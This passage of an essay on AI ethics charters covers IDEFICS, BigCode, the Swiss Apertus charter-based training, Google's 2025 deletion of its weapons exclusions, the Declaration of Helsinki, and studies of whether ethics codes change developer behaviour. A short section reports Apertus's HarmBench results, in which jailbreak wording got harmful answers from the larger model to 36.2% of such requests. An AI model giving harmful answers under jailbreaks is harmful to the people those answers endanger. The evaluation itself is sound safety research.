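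The environment is not among the charter's values, so the choice of location broke no commitment. Readers can question the choice only because the team published the figures. The total is probably too low, because the estimate for the smaller model matches the electricity its processors alone would use at 400 watts each, excluding cooling. The training time for the larger model also differs without explanation, from 28 days in the card to about 14 in *OBELICS*, and the shorter time would roughly halve the largest item in the total.

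### Whether the charter made the difference

There is fairly good evidence that the charter influenced the dataset. The group wrote the charter before building the dataset, and the researchers who built it say the charter's values shaped their filters. They give two specific examples, and both steps appear in the description of the data. Their account is more credible because they also list what they failed to do.

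It is much harder to know what they would have done without a charter. The people who wrote it already cared about these problems, and that concern could explain both the charter and the filters. Most of their text filters came from BigScience's earlier dataset. Their paper also includes a conference checklist with questions about consent, personal information and offensive content, which they would have had to answer anyway. Consent, their clearest example, is not one of the charter's five values. The nearest entry is the ban on violating copyright and other rights.

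The filters also removed only 0.047% of the images and 1% of the documents, which cannot have hurt the model much. Better evidence of the charter's influence would be a decision to give up something the team wanted, such as a large source of data. Minutes of a meeting at which someone cited the charter and the others changed their plan would also help. Under the charter, the group was to record how it put its values into practice, but the paper's account of this is only a few paragraphs long. To separate the effect of the charter from the effect of its authors, a researcher would need similar teams that worked without one.

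### BigCode's record of its decisions

BigCode documented more of its reasoning. In its governance card, Hughes and colleagues explain what the project did about consent and privacy, so readers can trace a value to a specific action and sometimes to a number.

BigCode's first measure was to select code by its licence. It built The Stack, its first dataset, from public code whose owners had chosen permissive licences. This respected a choice programmers had made, whereas the multimodal group included every image unless someone had objected. But many programmers had chosen their licences before anyone trained large models on code. A programmer who was happy for others to use her sorting function may not have wanted to help build a product that competes with her.

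BigCode therefore built a tool, "Am I in The Stack", that lets programmers enter their username on GitHub, the source of the code, to see which of their projects are in the dataset and ask for their removal. By the time BigCode trained StarCoder, 44 people had opted out. That is a small fraction of GitHub's many millions of users, but like the share of withdrawn images in OBELICS, it is ambiguous. Perhaps few programmers objected, or few knew about the tool.

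Opting out also works badly once other people have copied the code. Suppose a programmer asks BigCode to remove her small library. BigCode can delete the projects under her username, but ten other people may have pasted her files into their own projects, and a search for her name won't find those copies. Anyone who downloaded The Stack before her request still has her code unless they update their copy, as BigCode asks them to. Her request also doesn't change models BigCode has already trained, so the tool is most useful to people who hear of it before training starts.

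BigCode built a tool for detecting personal information, which the multimodal group lacked. It paid about 1,400 people in 35 countries to mark names, email addresses, passwords and similar details in samples of code, then trained the detector on their work. The detector reached an F1 score of about 90%. This score combines the share of real personal details that the detector finds with the share of its findings that are correct. If both are 90%, then out of 1,000 real details the detector finds 900 and misses 100, and it marks 100 harmless pieces of text by mistake. In a dataset with millions of such details, many would remain. A single score also doesn't show whether the detector misses some types of detail more than others, and a missed password may do more damage than a missed name.

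The annotators earned $7.30 an hour, and BigCode recruited only in countries where that sum would buy at least as much as the highest minimum wage in the United States. Publishing the rate lets outsiders debate whether it was fair, but few dataset projects do so. A smaller team working with photographs could not simply have copied BigCode's method, because BigCode had two companies behind it and personal details in code often follow regular patterns. Still, its detector shows that "tool availability" depends partly on what a project decides to fund.

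Like the multimodal group's paper, this record cannot show what BigCode would have done without stated values. Its advantage is that critics can check particular claims and dispute the reasons for them.

### Training a model on its charter

The projects described so far used charters to guide people's decisions. The Swiss universities behind the Apertus models also used theirs as training material. The Swiss AI Charter, dated August 2025, has 11 articles containing 68 numbered clauses. Many would suit a chatbot in any country, such as the requirement to separate facts from speculation. Others draw on Swiss political traditions. Under Article 7, the model should build consensus, prefer local and decentralised solutions, and encourage "steady, careful steps instead of abrupt or radical shifts". Favouring gradual change is itself a political position, and it is in some tension with the same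 article's requirement for neutral information.

The method follows "constitutional AI", an approach published in 2022 by researchers at the company Anthropic that uses a language model to judge answers by written principles. Hernández-Cano and colleagues applied it only to controversial questions. For everything else, they used an existing program that scores answers for general quality.

To find the controversial questions, they first had a language model rate each question from 0 to 3 by how far the answer would depend on a person's ideology. A question about the capital of France gets 0, and one about whether parents may withdraw their children from certain lessons gets 3. The best combination of model and instructions that the team tested was right 73.4% of the time, so it probably misrated a fair number of questions.

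Several models then answered each controversial question as different imaginary people, one of whom held the charter's values. The team added ten answers from Apertus itself. Alibaba's language model Qwen3-32B judged the answers on a scale from 1 to 9. The team averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, instead of taking only the most likely one. If the judge assigned a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, the score was 7.4. The judge then compared the five best answers in pairs to rank them more precisely.

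For training, the team converted each score into a rank among the ten answers from Apertus:

R = (number of the ten answers that score no higher than this one) / 10

An answer that matches or beats eight of them has an R of 0.8. Training then moves the model towards this target:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(R / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β, which the team also adjusted for the length of each answer, controls how far the model may move from its earlier behaviour. Answers with a high rank become more likely and the others less likely. Because R depends only on the order of the scores, it makes no difference whether the judge is strict or generous. However, if all ten answers violate the charter, the least bad one still gets a high rank.

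#### What the judge measured

The team numbered the clauses so that the judge could base its evaluations on the text. But they told the judge to answer with only a number, without thinking or explaining. This saved computing time, but nobody can see which clause lowered a score, even though the charter says that the model should value transparent reasoning as much as the outcome.

To check the judge, the team had Qwen3-32B worsen a good answer in steps, for example by adding false facts, typing errors or contradictions, and then tested whether the scores reflected the damage. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge can detect poor writing, but a weak test of whether it can assess Swiss neutrality, because an answer can be accurate, well organised and strongly partisan. Qwen3-32B also scored the answers it had damaged. A better check would have compared its scores with those of Swiss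 readers on real political questions.

#### What Swiss residents thought of it

Hernández-Cano and colleagues surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter itself. Participants read each article in full and rated how far AI chatbots should follow it, on a five-point scale from "always/definitely yes" to "always/definitely not". The team reports average agreement of 97.3%, excluding neutral answers. Agreement was lowest, at 92.6%, for the article against giving licensed professional advice.

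Some of these figures are inconsistent. The agreement rates for the 11 articles average 96.4%, but recalculating them from the published shares of answers gives 96.9%. The number of participants is also unclear. The team says it used only answers from people who passed an attention check, roughly 88%, which would leave about 143 of the 163 participants. But several answers have a share of 0.5%, and one person's answer can round to 0.5% only if at least 182 people answered. Since 163 is 88% of 185, the most likely explanation is that 185 people took part, 163 passed the check, and the published shares include everyone. None of this changes the overall result. Even when neutral answers are included in the total, about 91% of responses favoured following the article in question.

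High agreement was unsurprising, however, because the survey asked about one article at a time and most of them are hard to oppose. Participants also had to give a single answer to each article, and some articles had as many as nine clauses. Someone who liked the courtesy in Article 3 but not its preference for compromise could not say so.

In a second, more revealing task, participants ranked the articles by importance. They put verified facts and sound reasoning first, and also ranked human control and preventing harm highly. They ranked collective decision-making, the most recognisably Swiss article, among the least important, along with long-term sustainability and the resolution of value conflicts. The team concludes that the charter captures shared Swiss values. The survey supports the claim that the values are shared, but it had no participants from other countries, so it cannot show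 that they are particularly Swiss.

#### Whether the model changed

The survey measured approval of the text, and the synthetic answers tested the judge. Neither measured whether the charter changed Apertus's behavior. The developers tested the finished models on standard safety questions, with mixed results. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, the larger model produced harmful answers to 10.3% of direct requests and 36.2% of requests that used jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's refusals). Some other open models did much better and some did worse.

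These results are a poor guide to the charter's effect, partly because they compare Apertus with other models, not with a version of Apertus trained without the charter. The team also used the charter's scores only for controversial questions, and the model may have learned most of its refusals from a general scoring program. The recommended instructions for chatbots include a summary of the charter, so careful, neutral answers may come from those instructions rather than from training. To isolate the effect of training, the team could train two versions that differ only in the charter's scores, give both the same new political questions without the summary, and ask Swiss readers to compare the answers without knowing which version produced them.

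#### What this adds and what it leaves out

Using a charter in training still has an advantage over publishing it for people to read. Any influence the charter has becomes part of the model's parameters, so it reaches even users who have never heard of the charter. And because the developers published the text and the judge's instructions, other researchers can repeat the scoring or try a different charter. But anyone who downloads an open model can train it further. The Apertus team accepts that further training can remove the model's safeguards, and it left resistance to jailbreaks to those who run the model as a service.

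A charter for a model's answers also doesn't govern how people made the model. One clause requires the AI to protect personal information and get explicit consent, but none of the 68 covers the consent of people who wrote the training texts, so a model trained on stolen diaries could still follow every clause.

The Apertus team dealt with data separately and in some ways went further than the multimodal group. Websites can use a robots.txt file to tell automated collectors to stay away. If a site's file blocked AI collectors in January 2025, the team dropped that site's pages, including those that others had gathered years earlier. This method covers text, which the register used for OBELICS did not. However, it follows the wishes of the site's operator, who may not have written the page.

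To stop the model from learning and reciting whole passages word for word, the team left some tokens out of the calculation that guides training. It then tested the model on books it had deliberately placed in the training data up to 128 times. On average, the model reproduced these no better than books it had never seen. Out of 10,672 test passages, it closely reproduced 22, all from famous works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear elsewhere on the web in slightly different versions. The team had a baseline for this measure and could show a result, but it had neither for the charter.

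The Swiss charter also omits labour. The program that scored answers to ordinary questions had learned from 26 million comparisons between answers, which its makers selected with help from people and AI. No clause in the charter covers such people's pay or what material they should have to read.

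## Why charters are provisional and how they are revised

A team can revise its charter when it finds a gap, and both of the best-known charters from 2022 allow for this. BigScience's members expected people to use their work in ways they could not foresee. They also gave a philosophical reason, describing ethics as "an ongoing process, not a time-fixed code with universal validity". The multimodal group thought its views were "very likely to change over time", and it had no settled definition of ethical AI.

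These reasons justify different amounts of change. An unforeseen misuse is a reason to add an entry to the content policy. If people began using an image model to work out where strangers live from photographs of their windows, the team could add that misuse and change nothing else. A new technical standard might replace a vague definition. The idea of ethics as a process, however, would support any revision, so it doesn't help distinguish good revisions from bad ones. A team that wants to drop a commitment needs a reason specific to that commitment.

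### Correcting a fact, replacing a means, dropping an end

The smallest changes correct facts. For example, BigScience could have updated the community size stated in its charter without affecting anyone's rights or expectations.

Replacing a means is a larger step, and BigScience's charter allowed for it by dividing the project's values into ends and means. When the project missed its target for widely spoken languages, its members could have written a new target into the charter and still claimed to pursue diversity.

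Dropping a goal is different because people may have joined the project for it. Suppose BigScience had decided, after training its model, that it no longer cared whether other researchers could repeat its experiments. A volunteer who had spent a year of evenings on the project because it promised repeatable experiments would have had a fair complaint, even if the decision was sensible.

A team that drops one of its charter's goals can often describe the change as replacing only the means of reaching it. For example, a ban on generating personal information is a means of protecting privacy. If the team replaces the ban with a filter that catches nearly all such output, the people in the training photographs have about as much protection as before. If the team replaces it with a sentence about respecting privacy, they have less. It is therefore better to judge a revision by what people who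 relied on the old wording have lost than by how the team describes it.

### What the two groups promised, and what they did

The multimodal group made a more specific promise to edit the charter itself, explain each change, and keep the history on GitHub, where anyone can see the date of an edit, the account that made it, and the lines it removed or added. Readers can compare the old and new wording without relying on the team's summary.

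In December 2024, the charter on Hugging Face's website still described the group's thinking "as of May 2022", with no explanation of any update. By then the company had released IDEFICS and Idefics2 under permissive licences that did not limit use as the charter had promised, so the charter needed a revision or at least a comment.

Open revision was not technically hard for the company's staff. In *ethical as a process*, a discussion on another Hugging Face page, yjernite proposed rewording mentions of "ethical AI" to emphasise the process. Another contributor approved the edit, and the proposal, its reason and its acceptance are all on record. This is a very small example, and agreement between two people is not much of a review. But the exchange took only a one-line explanation and a one-line reply, which the multimodal group could also have managed.

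BigScience promised to review its charter "when needed" and "from time to time", but it set no date and named nobody to decide when a review was needed. The public folder that holds the text, BigScience's *ethical-charter* (2022), contains three copies uploaded in June 2022. A contributor added a web page version on 12 July, according to BigScience's history of a proposed change. In mid-2025, BigScience's list of files showed nine changes, none of which revised the three original copies. Apart from the uploads, the changes only set up the folder and edited a short accompanying file. The web version still describes BigScience's model as a future one, although the contributor added it in the week BigScience released the model.

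There is no sign that either group revised the substance of its charter. This could mean that the texts remained adequate, but the outdated facts in BigScience's charter suggest that nobody was checking it. The workshop closed within weeks of the upload, and its members dispersed. After that, a former organiser with access to the folder could have edited the text but could not have claimed the members' agreement.

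Leaving the charter unchanged was probably right in that situation, since later readers need to know what the members adopted. But people still use the model, and its licence mentions the charter in its preamble. The project could have added a closing note saying when it ended, which commitments it had met, and whether anyone still answered questions. Without one, readers may think the promise of future review still applies.

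### Google's removal of its list of forbidden uses

Google's AI Principles show what can happen when an organisation revises its own commitments. They apply to the whole company, so the case is not direct evidence about project charters, but it concerns a specific prohibition that people inside and outside the company had come to rely on.

Google published the principles in June 2018, after employees objected to its work on a military contract. Besides seven general objectives, it listed four kinds of application that it would not design or deploy:

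- technologies likely to cause overall harm;
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone do so;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

Google's list of exclusions never ruled out all military work. Google said at the time that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, healthcare for veterans, and search and rescue. It also called the principles "concrete standards" but kept the right to change them. A later version, Google's *AI Principles*, ends the list of exclusions with "this list may evolve".

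On 4 February 2025, Google removed all four exclusions. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the deletion for Bloomberg in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, after seeing screenshots of the earlier page. When they asked Google for comment, a spokesperson sent them a company blog post published that day. Google also put a note above its original 2018 announcement to say that the principles have changed and where to find the new version, but did not explain there what is different.

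#### The company's reasons

Two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote the post, Google's *Responsible AI*. They argued that AI had grown from a specialised research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that governments and standards bodies now published common frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win. They wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security".

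Only the last argument is directly about weapons. A general-purpose model makes it harder to decide in advance which uses to forbid, but Google had already allowed for this in 2018, when it said it would consider whether it was supplying a general tool or building for a particular customer. The common frameworks don't replace the list either. The American risk management framework that the post mentions is a guide to managing risks and doesn't forbid companies from building weapons.

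Someone can reasonably believe that a democracy needs advanced AI for its national security and that a company protected by that democracy should help. But Manyika and Hassabis did not say that they had removed the exclusions, so they never had to explain why this belief also required dropping the exclusion for surveillance that violates international norms.

Google's *Our AI Principles* replaces the list with three general commitments: bold innovation, responsible development and collaboration. The company promises "appropriate human oversight" to align its work with international law and human rights, and says the likely benefits should substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. Google could therefore argue that it still aims to avoid harm and has changed only the means. But an employee who objects to a weapon can no longer point to a promise not to build it, as she could in 2018. She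 now has to show that the weapon's risks outweigh its benefits, and the company itself makes that judgment.

#### The critics' replies

In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse Its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), the researcher Matt Mahmoudi calls the change a "dangerous precedent". Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) concludes that voluntary guidelines cannot replace enforceable law. It concedes that outsiders could not tell how closely Google had followed the old principles, but notes that Google's workers "were at least able to cite them" when they objected to a project. On this account, the deletion took away commitments that employees could cite, even if those commitments had never stopped a contract.

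NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* is more measured, and accepts that Google understandably wants to stay competitive. It also points out that the EU's AI Act does not cover military applications. This means Google removed its own limit in an area where the most detailed AI legislation sets none. The laws of war still apply, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, but the centre doubts that current AI models are reliable enough to comply with them.

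Three American senators focused on the procedure in a letter of 19 February, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2025). They complained that the blog post did not mention the removal and gave no guidance on which technologies Google would or would not develop. They asked for the company's reasons, and whether it would consult workers, experts and affected communities before starting any work that conflicted with the 2018 principles.

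#### The position in late 2026

Google has kept the shorter text. ConductAtlas, a service that monitors companies' published policies, had recorded no change to the principles by October 2026. Richardson and King (2026) wrote in *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* that Google was applying the principles to its products and research.

In April 2026, Google announced an agreement to supply AI for classified military work, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Under the terms given in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, the Pentagon may use Google's models for any lawful government purpose, but not for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and several other companies signed similar agreements. Google's Gemini was already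 in the Pentagon's generative AI portal when ChatGPT and Grok joined it in August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026).

The 2018 list might not have prevented the agreement. Google could have argued that injuring people is not the main purpose of a general model, and the old principles permitted much military work. But many weapons are lawful, so the new terms allow some uses that the old list was written to exclude.

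The research engineer Sofia Liguori resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel. She told the BBC that the company's direction had made her doubt its commitment to its stated values, and that colleagues were afraid to speak. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI Principles, gives employees safe channels for raising concerns and forbids retaliation. Turner reports in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* that Hassabis insisted the principles "haven't changed". The record supports this for the current version, but that version differs from the 2018 one, so readers need a dated history of the changes.

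#### What carries over to a project

A research project rarely has a defence contract to win or shareholders to satisfy, so it faces less pressure to drop a prohibition. It also loses much of its control over a model once people have downloaded it, and later changes to the charter don't change the licence on copies they already have.

Project charters have the same procedural weakness. Whoever controls the web page can delete a sentence, and the people who relied on it may hear of the change from someone else or not at all. Those people include volunteers who contributed because of the charter and programmers who chose not to withdraw their code. Journalists are less likely to watch a project's page for changes than Google's.

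### How doctors revise the Declaration of Helsinki

Medical researchers have a much more formal procedure. In 1964 the World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, adopted the Declaration of Helsinki, a statement of ethical principles for research on people. Its General Assembly has revised the text eight times, in 1975, 1983, 1989, 1996, 2000, 2008, 2013 and 2024. Changes to the Association's ethical policies need three quarters of the votes. The Association keeps the earlier versions available.

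A working group of national associations spent about two and a half years on the 2024 revision, holding meetings in several regions and inviting public comments on drafts. The revised Declaration replaces research "subjects" with "participants". It says that everyone involved in medical research, not only doctors, should uphold its principles, and that researchers should engage with participants and their communities before, during and after a study. It confirms that the principles still apply in public health emergencies. It also says that researchers should weigh the harm of excluding vulnerable groups against the harm of including them, because a group always left out of research may receive treatments that haven't been tested on people like them.

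Most of these changes extend the Declaration's original aims or find better means to them, but an earlier, disputed change is harder to classify. In 2000, the Association restricted the use of placebos (dummy treatments) when a proven treatment already existed. Two years later, after researchers objected, it added a "note of clarification" that allowed placebos in such cases for compelling scientific reasons, or for minor conditions if participants faced no extra risk of serious harm. Critics saw the note as a reversal rather than a clarification, but they could quote both texts and knew which body to argue with.

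The procedure has drawbacks. Eleven years passed between the last two revisions, and machine learning changed almost completely in that time. Doctors' associations vote on revisions without research participants. Revision can also lead institutions that depend on the text to stop using it. In 2008, the American drug regulator stopped requiring certain foreign trials to follow the Declaration and referred to good clinical practice instead, partly because the Association could change its text in ways that conflicted with American law. A licence that mentions a charter has the same problem on a smaller scale, which its drafters can avoid by naming a dated version.

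### A log of ethical problems

A small team could not run a procedure like this, and PastForward AI, a project at Belgium's Royal Institute for Cultural Heritage, plans something lighter. According to its page *Ethics and data*, the team will, by the project's twelfth month, write a framework for assessing ethical questions. It also keeps an "AI ethics issue log" throughout the project, recording dilemmas, decisions and the measures adopted to reduce harm. The log feeds into a final ethics report.

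Suppose a model translates an old catalogue entry and replaces an offensive colonial term with a neutral one. Readers no longer see the insult, but they also can't see how the museum once described people. A log entry could record this problem, the decision to show both versions, and the requirement that a curator check each one. If ten similar entries followed, the team would have good evidence that its framework needed a rule about historical language.

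Such a log would have suited the multimodal group, which promised to document how it applied its values but had no set format for doing so. The final report would have helped BigScience, because it gives a project one last task before its members disperse. But PastForward AI does not specify who may add entries or whether outsiders can read the log. A team would also learn little from the log if it recorded only the problems it solved.

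### When a revision becomes an abandonment

An organisation that drops a commitment may describe this as an update, and readers often can't tell from the new text alone whether that description is fair. The cases suggest four things to check.

| | Dated history | Stated reasons | Notice to people who relied on the text | Someone entitled to object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal charter | Promised | Promised | Not promised | Outsiders may send feedback |
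| BigScience charter | Public file history | Not promised | Not promised | Members, while the workshop lasted |
| Google, 2025 | Dated note without the changes | For the new principles, not for the deletion | A link to the new text | Staff may raise concerns |
| Declaration of Helsinki, 2024 | Earlier versions available | Discussed in public | Drafts before adoption | National associations vote; the public may comment |

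A correction needs only the dated history. When a team replaces a means, it should also give its reasons, so that readers can judge whether the new means will work as well. When it drops an end, it should also give people a right to object and notify them before the change, because an objection can hardly influence a decision the team has already carried out. The right to object need not be a veto, but someone should at least have to answer the objection.

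The multimodal group could have used such a procedure to revise its ban on generating personal information, which made no exception for public figures. It could have published a narrower ban next to the old one, explained that the new one still covered private individuals, and announced the proposal on its dataset and model pages a month in advance. Someone who had appeared in the news once, as the victim of a crime, might have replied that the new wording treated her as a public figure. The group might then have added an exception, or kept its wording and told her why. If it had instead deleted the ban on the day it released a tool for identifying strangers, she could not have objected to the change until the tool was already in use.

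## Whether written principles change what developers do

IDEFICS and BigCode stated their values and documented careful work, but their records cannot show how the same people would have worked without a charter. Researchers have come closer to an answer by studying related documents, such as professional codes, ethics statements and company principles.

### Why principles worked better in medicine

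Mittelstadt expects written principles to achieve less in AI than in medicine, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: a shared aim, a long professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and ways to hold people accountable. A single research project can supply some of these itself.

Doctors share an aim, and they also have a fiduciary duty to their patients, which means they must put the patients' interests first. Developers in companies owe such a duty to shareholders. Members of a project can agree on an aim, as they did at BigScience, but this does not oblige anyone to speak for the people in the training data. The nearest substitute for a fiduciary duty would be to give that job to a named member or, better, to an outsider.

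No machine learning project can build up, in a year or two, the kind of history behind medicine's ethical codes. The American Medical Association's code dates from 1847 and has grown from a text about professional conduct into detailed opinions on particular practices. The codes of computing societies are short and theoretical by comparison. A project can still leave a record of its own decisions for later teams, as BigCode did.

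A project is best placed to supply methods for putting its principles into practice. Doctors seldom reason directly from broad principles, because hospital policies and earlier cases have already turned those principles into rules. Computing has methods for building values into a design, but researchers have mostly tried them in universities, which Mittelstadt thinks are more receptive to ethical concerns than companies. This is more encouraging for a research project than for a company. For example, a team that values privacy can decide what counts as a personal detail, test a filter for such details on a sample, and record the result.

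Accountability is the hardest of the four. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose her licence and her living. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional societies in computing, can expel members, but they can usually keep programming because few countries require a licence to do so. A project can exclude a volunteer, and the licence for its work may give it some power over users. But it needs someone else with power over its leaders, such as a funder or an employer, to hold them to account. Mittelstadt suggests that governments may have to license the developers of high-risk systems.

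Medicine's history suggests that accountability matters a great deal. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 required the consent of people who took part in experiments. Yet in the Tuskegee study, American government researchers continued to leave Black men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after the code appeared. The scandal led to a federal law in 1974 and to the binding rules under which American universities now review research on people.

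### Ethics washing and the value of something to cite

Critics use the term "ethics washing" when an organisation promotes an image of ethical conduct to improve its reputation. Smith, Luka and colleagues (2025), in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, point out that it usually involves cheap, low-risk activities such as publishing principles, whereas companies find internal audits harder to carry out and adopt them less often. In their view, a statement becomes ethics washing when the organisation does not turn it into regular practice. A reader therefore cannot tell from a charter's text alone whether it is ethics washing.

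Defenders of public commitments reply that these commitments give critics something to cite. Human Rights Watch made this point about Google's old principles. According to earlier business ethics research mentioned in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018), a code similarly gives employees a reason to refuse unethical work. Some of the product managers Smith and colleagues interviewed also said that principles from leadership helped them argue for priorities other than speed.

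A company may publish principles for the sake of its reputation, and its staff may still quote them later in a dispute. Their case is stronger when the promise is precise. However, the evidence that quoting principles changes decisions is thin. It consists of arguments and recollections, with no count of how often this has happened.

### Reading a code

McNamara and colleagues ran an experiment with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half, chosen at random, that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the others that the backbone was the ACM code of ethics, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then read 11 short cases based on real dilemmas, and in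 each chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the cases, for students or professionals. In one case, a developer could download data to a personal hard drive and work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the professionals, 84% chose to stay late, whether or not they had seen the code. In another case, modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, 21 of the 49 professionals who had seen the code were willing to build software that would cheat a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

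The study is good evidence against a large effect, but it could have missed a moderate one. In a case about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who had seen the code chose a particular action, compared with 50% of the others. Because testing each case separately makes chance findings more likely, the researchers applied a stricter statistical standard, and even this gap did not meet it. A larger sample might have shown whether the gap was due to chance.

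Another weakness is that participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they would do under pressure from a deadline or a manager. The comparison group had also heard that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a detailed code with a general reminder. Participants did not help write the code, unlike members of a project that drafts its own charter.

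One unplanned result was more encouraging. None of the 19 students who mentioned recognising the Volkswagen story would build the cheating software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would. McNamara and colleagues suggest that linking decisions to well-known scandals may influence developers more than a code does. But students who follow the news may differ from their classmates in other ways, and only one professional mentioned the story.

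Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020), in *Biased Programmers?*, measured what engineers built. About 400 people, most of them on a university machine learning course and the rest freelancers, wrote programs to predict 20,000 people's mathematics scores from details such as those on a job application. The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups:

- one received training data that did not properly represent the population;
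- one received representative data;
- one received the unrepresentative data with a short, non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased;
- one received the unrepresentative data, the reminder and a plainly written paper on how to correct for such data.

Representative data reduced bias the most. The reminder made predictions more accurate, but mainly by reducing their variance, or scatter. If a program's predictions for one group are on average ten points too low, less scatter would only cluster them more tightly around the same wrong average. Engineers who understood the technical paper reduced bias, but most did not follow its advice, and their programs did worse than those of engineers who received only the reminder.

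This experiment is more realistic than one based on imaginary cases, although most participants were doing graded homework and it tested a reminder, which is much shorter than a charter. It suggests that a project with a limited budget would reduce bias more by improving its data than by circulating a text about bias. Such a text can still help if it leads someone to pay for better data.

Research outside computing suggests the same. In several earlier experiments, people who had seen a code made fewer unethical choices, while other experiments found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) which found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes made a difference only where organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture.

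### Writing a statement

People who write an ethics statement have to think about their own work, which they can avoid when they read someone else's code of ethics. The largest trial of this idea was in 2020, when the NeurIPS conference required every paper to discuss its broader impact. The statement did not count towards the page limit, and the conference gave authors little official guidance on how to write one.

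*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara et al., 2021) examines a sample of 300 statements and records whether authors described good or bad consequences, how specific and certain they were, and what they recommended doing about harms. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst et al., 2021) collects all 1,898 statements and compares them by subject, country and type of institution. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte et al., 2026) cites both analyses among research that found authors vary in how much they discuss harms and limitations.

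These analyses show what authors were willing to write, but not whether writing it changed their research. Writing the statement could rarely have changed much, because authors submitted it with the finished paper.

Authors also had little reason to be frank. In *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), Carina Prunkl and colleagues note that research funders' application forms tend to ask about public benefit, so an applicant gains little by describing a danger. An author who describes possible misuse in detail to a conference reviewer is in much the same position.

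NeurIPS replaced its broader impact statement with a checklist in 2021. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) argues that long checklists teach researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy, and that researchers' answers do not reach the paper's readers. It found that AI music papers often left out ethics statements or included ones that avoided the ethical questions. It recommends asking for the statement a week before the paper is due. This might prompt more thought, but it would still be far too late to change the data.

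*Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, shows how little the checklist can require. When asked to justify their claim that they had followed the conference's code of ethics, the researchers repeated the claim in one sentence. They answered "No" when asked whether the paper discussed both good and bad effects on society. These answers are honest, and a paper on statistics may have few harms to report, but a team with a more dangerous project could complete the checklist just as quickly.

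### Answering to a reviewer

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review is the closest test of ethical reflection at the start of a project. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year. Researchers who applied to a large AI funding programme had to submit a statement, usually about a page long, on the risks their project posed to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to state principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design applied them. The university released the money only after the review was complete.

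At least two academics from different fields read each statement and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel could approve a project, ask for a reply or, as a last resort, recommend against funding. In the first year, it reviewed 41 proposals and asked for replies on 16, including all six large ones. It eventually supported every project.

One large project was developing AI tutors for schools. The panel asked what would stop schools from using them to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team promised to design its tools for use with a teacher in the room and to test them with varied groups of students. A medical team that wanted to measure stress at work had written only that it would take privacy seriously. After two rounds of questions, it agreed to explain the design's privacy protections in every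 paper it published.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the leaders of the 35 smaller projects and heard from 23 projects. Of the researchers who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. Most of the published percentages fit a total of 26 people, so the 58% probably means 15 individuals rather than a share of projects.

Sixteen researchers from 15 projects took part in the interviews, and four could name a specific change they had made. Two of these changes were significant, and one was to the main research question of a team studying buildings and well-being, which considered putting privacy at the centre of its work. Six others said it was too early to tell but expected some influence. Five reported no change, and the last said the panel's advice had come after the data were in place.

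All of these figures are self-reported by researchers who knew the university wanted the review to succeed. People outside the review and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which may have made it easier for participants to complain. But the study had no comparison group, and a few participants had chosen this funding programme because of the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how participants thought about ethics beforehand.

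The panel's comments are stronger evidence that reviewers contribute something. On 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. A team that writes a charter alone would probably miss some of the same risks. The prospect of review also had an effect. One engineer said his team spent two hours thinking of ways its technology could be used harmfully because it did not want to be embarrassed in front of the panel.

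By November 2024, the programme had reviewed more than 160 proposals, according to a letter Stanford HAI (2024) sent to the National Science Foundation. Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. The university had also given researchers a template with specific questions, which many had asked for after the first year. One team, which wanted to predict whether new chemicals were toxic, realised from the template's examples that someone could use its tool to design poisons. Its request for further help led the programme to develop guidance on misuse in biomedicine. But the letter includes no new count of the projects that changed, so the best figures are still those from the first year.

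#### Review after the work is done

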